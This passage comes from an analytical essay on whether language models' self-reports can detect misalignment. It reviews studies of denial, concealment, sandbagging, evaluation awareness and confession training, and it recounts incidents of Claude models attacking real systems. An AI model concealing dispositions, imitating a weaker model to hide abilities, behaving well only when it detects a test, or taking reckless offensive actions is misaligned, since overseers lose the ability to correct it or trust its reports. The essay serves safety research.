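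They also rewrote the questions in different styles, from bureaucratic to slang. Llama 4 Maverick had denied any bad behaviour on PropensityBench, but when the questions combined slang with a remark that models do this all the time, it reported a rate above zero in 9 of 23 conditions. Its estimates correlated with its behaviour at about +0.47. The result held when they repeated the test. Slang alone produced a rate above zero in only one condition. The combination didn't work on the other models they tried, which still denied everything or gave answers with no clear relation to their behaviour.

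Maverick evidently had some relevant information that its usual denial concealed. It is less clear whether that information was about Maverick itself. In the same development data, the average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's conduct on PropensityBench with a correlation of +0.38, so Maverick could have done about as well by judging which situations would tempt any AI agent. To rule this out, the researchers would have to ask Maverick the same slang question about AI agents in general.

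### Why more admissions did not mean more self-knowledge

If a model knows where it misbehaves and only pressure keeps it from saying so, removing the pressure should make its answers accurate. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, it mostly did not. Rewordings that pushed models to give answers above zero consistently lowered the correlation between the answers and the models' behaviour. The generic question removed most of the understatement, but it was no better at revealing what was particular to each model.

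They also tested whether a model's answers reflect self-knowledge when the question is about "you" rather than AI agents in general. For each condition, they compared the difference between these two answers with the difference between the model's measured rate of misbehaviour and the other models' average. A model that draws on facts about itself should lower its estimate less when asked about itself in conditions where it misbehaves more than others do. In four versions of this comparison, the correlations were between −0.03 and +0.05.

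Self-flattery changed how much misconduct the models admitted, but the change was unrelated to how each model differed from the rest. This is the study's best evidence for missing self-knowledge, because a model that knew about its misconduct and was only partly concealing it would probably have left some trace of that knowledge.

Some models' answers about sycophancy were inversely related to their behaviour. These models rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they gave in most. This need not be deliberate deception, because the small Qwen models made the same kind of error about their preferences in washing machines, which they had no reason to hide.

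Blandfort and Pawar still say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, because both can produce the same transcript. A model hiding a habit would have reason to answer as an average assistant would, and the controls would classify that answer as generic. It might also distrust a promise of anonymity or work out the purpose of a list experiment.

Trained suppression is even harder to rule out with these methods, because deniability only removes the consequences of an admission, and trained suppression doesn't depend on those consequences. A model that denies using forbidden tools because training rewarded such denials may also leave that item out when it reports only how many items on a list apply to it. The null result in the list experiment is therefore better evidence against strategic concealment than against a trained habit of denial.

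To explain the results, strategic concealment would also have to work in much the same way across models from six developers, and it would have to cover hand-offs as well as misconduct, since the models gave generic answers about both. Missing self-knowledge, combined with some suppression, is the simpler explanation for most of the results.

### Training models on their own behaviour

If models lack self-knowledge, they may be able to learn it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on records of their own behaviour to predict one of their tendencies. This was how much more readily a model affirms a kind of behaviour when affirming it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". Models differ a lot in this, so describing a typical model would not predict a particular model's tendency well. On kinds of behaviour held out from training, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's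 predictions and its own tendency rose from −0.17 to about +0.72 after fine-tuning.

The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe. The measured tendency moved by 0.27 on average in Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. A model whose behaviour changes a lot may have learned to describe how it behaved before training. The researchers therefore measured each model's behaviour again after training, and they suggest that reports and behaviour would need repeated rounds to settle.

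A change in behaviour can also be mistaken for a gain in self-knowledge. Gemma's self-reports about discrimination improved by 0.41 after training. But its behaviour had also become more typical, so the other models' average predicted it better too, by 0.12. About 0.29 of the improvement was therefore specific to Gemma. All four models made some model-specific gain on discrimination, but they did not improve consistently on accuracy or sycophancy.

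The researchers then tried the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, with 30,000 examples of a model's own responses. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its self-reports about how often it would do things barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19.

Models mostly kept denying their bad behaviour on PropensityBench after the training as well. Llama was a partial exception. After training on its own rates, its self-reports went from 0 to +0.35, but its predictions from the exact items fell from +0.51 to −0.13, so the improvement is weak evidence that it understood its conduct better. Blandfort and Pawar propose training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations, which might show whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't report it.

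### Claims that models make about others but not themselves

Plisiecki and colleagues study how training shapes what models say about themselves, without measuring whether it is true. They propose two processes. In *persona installation*, a model's later training as an assistant leads it to describe itself warmly, as having positive feelings and a sense of meaning. In *attribution gating*, the same training suppresses first-person claims to distress, loss of control, personal flaws or risky ambitions such as gaining power, though the model can still make those claims on behalf of someone else.

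Models answered a questionnaire of 48 statements both as themselves and as a typical person. In one group of 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim bad states scored 0.19 on distress when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most willing quarter scored 0.54 as themselves and 0.58 as a typical person.

The evidence for persona installation is strong. The warm self-portrait became more pronounced in 62 of the 67 open models that the researchers tested before and after the later training. The evidence for gating is mixed. Willingness to claim the bad states rose by 0.04 on average, whereas a general suppression would have lowered it, and the effect varied widely between developers. Willingness fell from 0.47 to 0.08 in one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters but rose in its predecessor. Larger models were less willing than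 smaller ones to make such claims, but only after the later training. Plisiecki and colleagues didn't predict this pattern and say that it needs confirmation.

The gap between a model's answers as a model and as a person doesn't prove concealment either. People do get distressed, so a model that attributes distress to a typical person and none to itself could be right about both. The gap also existed, though it was weaker, before the later training.

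Both teams find that models answer differently when the subject is themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also measured behaviour, and found that the answers contain little information about the particular model even when the subject changes. In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, models spoke freely when answering for a simulated human, but in the PropensityBench questions that Blandfort and Pawar used, models also denied misconduct on behalf of other named AI models. If one trained habit explains both results, it must affect what models say about AI models in general, not only what they say about themselves.

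### Stated and measured dispositions

The 2026 study *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compares what 25 models say they would recommend with the advice they give. The models rated statements from 1 to 7, for example on whether people should think before acting. They then advised users on realistic dilemmas based on the same statements, such as whether to confront a colleague immediately. The study compares the ratings with the advice only where fewer than 70% of human raters agreed on what to do, to avoid cases with an obvious right answer.

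The models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, empathetic or assertive than others, which suggests poor self-knowledge. Even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with giving the corresponding advice less often. Every model also rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, though most recommended the impulsive option more than half of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the models had to choose one of two options in close dilemmas, and somebody who is generally cautious might choose the bolder option in many of them.

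*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a similar result for traits chosen to suit chatbots. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as excessive refusal, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' answers to users. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.40 for verbosity and −0.14 for guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse.

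Contreras suggests that training rewards caution more than brevity, so models describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. This would be a small transfer gap caused by pressure. But with only 25 models the uncertainty is large, and both intervals include zero. Boldness also had a correlation of only 0.10, and models have no obvious reason to conceal how bold they are.

In all three comparisons with behaviour, a model's description of itself was a poor guide to how it differs from other models, for both bad traits and fairly harmless ones. Only Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model about AI agents in general, so only their study can show that the self-descriptions are generic as well as inaccurate. In the other two studies, a model might have had some self-knowledge that a rating scale failed to capture. One reason to suspect this is that Contreras found that direct statements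 and short scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders, so at least one format must have been a poor measure of whatever the models knew.

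## How each misreading changes trust in self-reports as a safety check

Suppose a developer asks a new model whether it ever sabotages its users' work, and the model says no. How much that answer should reassure the developer depends on how likely it seemed before the interview that the model was misaligned, how often misaligned models admit to sabotage, and how often well-behaved models falsely admit to it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these three probabilities.

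### What one answer is worth

Let p be the probability of misalignment before the interview, r the admission rate and f the false admission rate. After the interview, the probability of misalignment is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f) if the model admits it, and

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)) if the model denies it.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned (p), a misaligned model has an 80% chance of admitting it (r), and a well-behaved model has a 2% chance of falsely admitting it (f). These numbers are invented, and nobody knows p for a real model. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned, and 40 of those admit it while 10 deny it. Of the 950 well-behaved models, 19 falsely admit to being misaligned and 931 deny it. Misaligned models therefore account for 10 of the 941 denials (1.1%) and 40 of the 59 admissions (68%).

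If the misaligned models conceal their misalignment and admit it only 10% of the time, 45 of them deny it and 5 admit it. A denial then barely changes the probability that a model is misaligned, leaving it at 4.6%, while an admission raises it to 21%.

| Models interviewed | Admission rate | False admission rate | Misaligned, after a denial | Misaligned, after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
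| Informed and frank | 80% | 2% | 1.1% | 68% |
| Concealing | 10% | 2% | 4.6% | 21% |
| Without self-knowledge | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Informed and frank, with many false admissions | 80% | 20% | 1.3% | 17% |

If models lack self-knowledge, misaligned and well-behaved ones say yes equally often, so the probability of misalignment stays at 5% whatever the answer. The last row uses a false admission rate close to the one Cooney and colleagues measured for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. That rate makes an admission nearly useless as evidence but hardly affects the value of a denial. A denial's value depends mostly on the admission rate among misaligned models, which is much harder to measure because measuring it requires misaligned models that resemble the one in question.

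Concealment and missing access can produce the same two rates, and therefore the same probabilities. The cause matters when the developer applies the rates from one trait or situation to another, or decides how to improve them.

### Too much trust in a model with a reason to hide

Suppose the developer measured the 80% and 2% rates by asking models about their taste in flats, then relies on the same rates when asking 1,000 models about sabotage. If the misaligned models conceal, 976 models will deny sabotage. The developer will estimate that each of these has a 1.1% chance of being misaligned, but the true chance is more than four times as high. If the developer skips expensive tests for every model whose estimated chance is below 2%, 45 misaligned models will get through, when the developer expected to miss about 10.

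An admission rate of 10% isn't especially pessimistic, because the AuditBench models given the harsher training against confession confessed on about 2% of prompts or fewer.

A developer who isn't sure whether misaligned models conceal can average over the possibilities. Suppose half of them would be frank, admitting misalignment 80% of the time, and half would conceal, admitting it 10% of the time. Together they admit it 45% of the time, and a denial lowers the probability of misalignment from 5% to 2.9%. This drop offers limited reassurance because the interview mostly screens out the frank models. Concealers make up 82% of the misaligned models that deny it, up from 50% before the interview.

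Self-reports become a weaker safety check if the developer retrains models that confess to a problem and releases those that don't. The retraining may repair some models and teach others to deny the problem, and both groups then pass the next interview. Repeating the interview adds little, because interviews are bad at catching the flawed models that remain.

### Too little trust in a model that knows

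The opposite mistake starts from the same low score. The developer sees that only 10% of the misaligned models admit to sabotage, concludes that models can't know such things about themselves, and stops asking. If the models are concealing, with a = 0.8 and g = 0.1, removing the pressure would raise the admission rate to 82%. A denial would then lower the probability of misalignment to about 1% and an admission would raise it to 68%, so the developer has given up a safety check that could have worked.

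Training the models in self-knowledge wouldn't help, because most of them already have it. A developer who sees no improvement after months of such training may take this as further proof that models can't introspect.

One of the censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues tested revealed nearly three times as many facts after honesty training as before it. Anyone who took the first score as a measure of what the model knew would have dismissed a model that had the information. Those facts were about the world, though, rather than the model's own dispositions. Giving up on interviews about dispositions might have lost very little information about the unmodified models that Blandfort and Pawar tested.

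Trusting self-reports too much is usually more dangerous than trusting them too little, because a developer could then use a misaligned model with fewer safeguards. A developer who trusts them too little loses one source of evidence but still has the others. That loss becomes dangerous when the other evidence is weak, for instance when a model sabotages work so rarely that nobody would find the sabotage without a hint from the model.

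### Treating ignorance as a lie

A developer may also mistake a model's missing self-knowledge for concealment. Suppose that none of 1,000 models can tell whether it is misaligned, and the developer presses or trains them until 70% admit to sabotage. Of the 700 that confess, 35 are misaligned and 665 are well behaved. That is the same 5% rate of misalignment as among all 1,000, so a confession is no evidence of misalignment. If the developer still assumes that well-behaved models falsely confess only 2% of the time, a confession will seem to raise the probability of misalignment from 5% to 65%. The developer would then retrain or withdraw hundreds of good models, and would take the confessions as proof that the models had been hiding something.

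Confession training could teach a model to invent faults if it rewarded admissions whether or not they were true. OpenAI's version rewards accuracy, and its grader could check each confession against a record of the task. A grader often has no such record for a confession about a disposition. If it treats every denial as evasive, the model learns to invent a fault because an honest denial earns no reward.

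The damage would outlast the training, because a model that has learned to invent faults may keep doing so in later interviews. With false admissions at 20%, even a population of models that otherwise know their faults and report them honestly gives about five false admissions for every true one. Investigators who follow up the false ones for a few weeks will probably stop reading the admissions.

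### Why a false "I can't" is harder to expose than a false "I can"

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a result about claims of ability that helps to explain why admissions and denials deserve different weight. The theory describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. If P(s) is what the agent perceives when it receives input s, then two inputs are the same to it whenever

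P(s₁) = P(s₂).

An agent's *partition* groups together the inputs it can't tell apart. The agent computes its reply from P(s) alone, so it must give the same reply to every input in a group.

Suppose a model claims that it can distinguish s₁ from s₂ when it can't. A tester who can distinguish them presents both and accepts only replies that fit the input. The model gives the same reply to both, which can be right for at most one, so the test refutes its claim. Now suppose the model can distinguish them but claims that it can't. It can give exactly the replies that a model without the ability would give, so no test of behaviour can refute its claim.

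In Mahran's example, a judge grades worked solutions whose reasoning may be valid or flawed, but reads only the final answer, a number from 0 to 9. One model misreads 8 as 3 and is caught as soon as the judge tries both numbers. Another notices every flaw in the reasoning but replies as if it had read only the answer, and the judge never finds out. If the judge treats failures as a sign of concealment, it accuses the model that misreads numbers and clears the one that is hiding an ability. Developers who treat ignorance as lying risk making the same mistake. Mahran recommends testing honest weak models alongside concealing ones to detect this error.

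The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The same input always gets the same reply, so the model carries no memory from one test to the next. Random choices count as part of the input. If the tester can't control them, a model that can't tell two inputs apart may pass on both by luck, with a probability of at most 1/4, or (1/4)ᵐ if the tester tries each input m times.
- The tester has to try both inputs of a pair that the model confuses. Trying every possible input is infeasible, so some false claims of ability will survive in practice.
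- The concealing model has to know how the weaker model would behave and be able to compute its replies. The theory shows that a perfect imitation exists, and leaves open whether any real model can produce one or would want to.
- Each pair of inputs is either distinguishable or not, whereas real perception comes in degrees.

The theory also covers abilities, not dispositions, so it applies to a denial of sabotage only by analogy. One half of the analogy works well, because a model with a tendency to sabotage can behave like a harmless model in every test, just as a model can hide an ability. No test would then contradict its denial.

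Behavior is weaker evidence for an admission of sabotage than for a claim of ability. A model can't fake an ability it lacks, but a harmless model could sabotage a task to support a false admission, and a model that truthfully admitted to sabotage could behave well when tested. An admission is still easier to act on than a denial, because it can name a situation to examine, and one clear case of sabotage in the records strongly supports it. A denial covers every situation the model may meet. To rule out a sabotage rate of one task in 1,000 with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without sabotage, and the result holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

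The proof applies only to testing a fixed model, so researchers can get around the result by changing the model. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to models' parameters. Models not told to underperform got worse as the noise grew. For models told to underperform, noise raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. Noise might also disrupt a trained denial, if the denial is more fragile than the model's knowledge of its trait. But noise could also make a model say yes at random, so researchers would need to add the same noise to models without the trait for comparison.

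### When a model knows that it is in a test

Mahran argues that a model that perceived no difference between tests and real work would have to behave the same way in both, so it could not behave well only during tests. This protection is weakening. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

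A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's audits tried to measure whether behaviour changed by having an investigator with interpretability tools look for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the model was hiding misconduct, playing along with an unrealistic scenario, or being a little more careful.

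Asking a model whether it is misaligned makes the purpose of the question obvious, so a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested can easily do so in an interview. The same awareness also weakens behavioural tests, which are the usual way to back up the interview.

Suppose a test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the interview and the test fail independently, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 4.6%, where the denial left it, to 1.9%. But if the models that conceal in interviews also recognise the test and behave well, a clean result leaves the probability at about 4.7%. The developer would then have no more reason for confidence than before the test, despite having two reassuring results.

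### What Anthropic does with its models' statements

Anthropic's published assessments use a model's self-reports as one source of evidence among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, bases its alignment assessment on pilot use, a review of the training data, automated audits, outside testing, targeted evaluations and analysis of the network's internal activity. It puts automated interviews about the model's circumstances in the section on model welfare, together with probes for emotion. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview also pairs self-reports with emotion probes in its welfare assessment.

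The internal analysis can reveal more than a model says unprompted. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its internal activity indicates that it knows at the time that these actions are transgressive. As with GPT-5.6 Sol and the faulty tests, a model can recognise a problem in the current task without knowing about a general tendency.

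Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. Another recent model, Opus 5, called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time because of its inability to introspect, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*.

The advice is good, but a disclaimer is also a self-report. "I can't introspect" is a claim of inability that testing can't refute, and a model could have learned to say it from human writing about AI or from its training as an assistant. A disclaimer that appears 97% of the time also doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Developers shouldn't stop looking for self-knowledge because a model disclaims it, just as they shouldn't stop looking for sabotage because a model denies it.

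Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of the training actually used, and the alignment assessment. It does not include the model's denials in this argument. It lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

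In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the evaluation organisation METR thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it had no interviews of its own to weigh. If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, that reason will weaken as models improve. More capable models may also be better at concealing, so their assurances would be a poor replacement.

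Anthropic has also used a model as a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether a draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review opened with a disclosure that Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest, because it is a Claude model and the draft assessed Claude models. It described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms, which Anthropic published: one section was too reassuring; a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked in; and Anthropic had removed the whole account of an especially informative incident.

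The model's criticisms and its praise deserve different treatment. Anthropic's staff can check their records to see whether the mechanism failed, and if it did, the criticism is useful whatever the model's motives. The overall verdict of "largely faithful" gives them nothing specific to check. A misaligned model would have a reason to give that verdict, and so would a well-behaved model that had missed something. The review tested the model's reading of documents, which is much easier than describing its own dispositions.

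### A stated belief that didn't explain the behaviour

Real incidents show why developers need to check what models say about their reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave the models real internet access.

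In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. As Anthropic notes, the environment contained clear evidence to the contrary, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. It may have trusted its instructions over the evidence and been honestly wrong, or the task may have pushed it towards a belief that allowed it to continue.

Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. So, at least in the edited version, its willingness to attack did not depend on the belief it had stated. This doesn't prove that the original statement was insincere, since someone can sincerely believe that a gun is a toy and still be willing to fire a real one. But a developer who had accepted the statement as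 the explanation would have fixed the configuration without addressing the model's willingness to attack.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, and the fourth was in a set that this scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged and found no other incidents as serious. Asking the models would have been a poor substitute, because a model in a new conversation has no memory of the exercise and could at best have described a general tendency.

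### Admissions as leads, denials as weak evidence

Even an unreliable interview can produce useful leads. In the concealing population, only 24 of 1,000 models admit to sabotage, but 5 of those 24 are misaligned. An investigator who starts with them will find a misaligned model about one time in five, compared with one in twenty when choosing at random. Interviews help in this way as long as misaligned models confess more often than the others, and asking takes very little effort.

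A check that finds no evidence to support a confession shouldn't clear the model completely. In the frank population, 40 misaligned and 19 well-behaved models confess. Suppose a search of the records would find evidence against 36 of the 40. If the search finds nothing, the model is one of the remaining 23, of which 4 are misaligned. The probability that it is misaligned is still 17%, more than three times what it was before the interview.

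Mahran also proves that if a model controls one source of information, such as its answers, and the overseer compares it with other sources the model can't influence, such as system logs, the model can mislead the overseer only about differences that all the other sources miss. So asking for a longer explanation doesn't help much, because the model controls that too. It is more useful to ask about things that leave a trace elsewhere, such as which files the model changed or when it would skip a test.

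A denial of a general tendency leaves no such trace. Counting it as reassurance would require evidence that similar models with the same kind of trait admit it at a high rate under similar pressure. Current studies don't provide that evidence. Most of the misaligned models they test are artificial, and unmodified models describe themselves too favorably when asked about misconduct, even where they show little knowledge of it.

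Relying on denials could also make them less informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Interviews could have the same problem. If a developer treats "no" as the passing answer and keeps adjusting the training until the model gives it, r will fall even if nobody intends to teach concealment. A developer could reduce this pressure by keeping interview transcripts out of training and release criteria, while still following up every admission.
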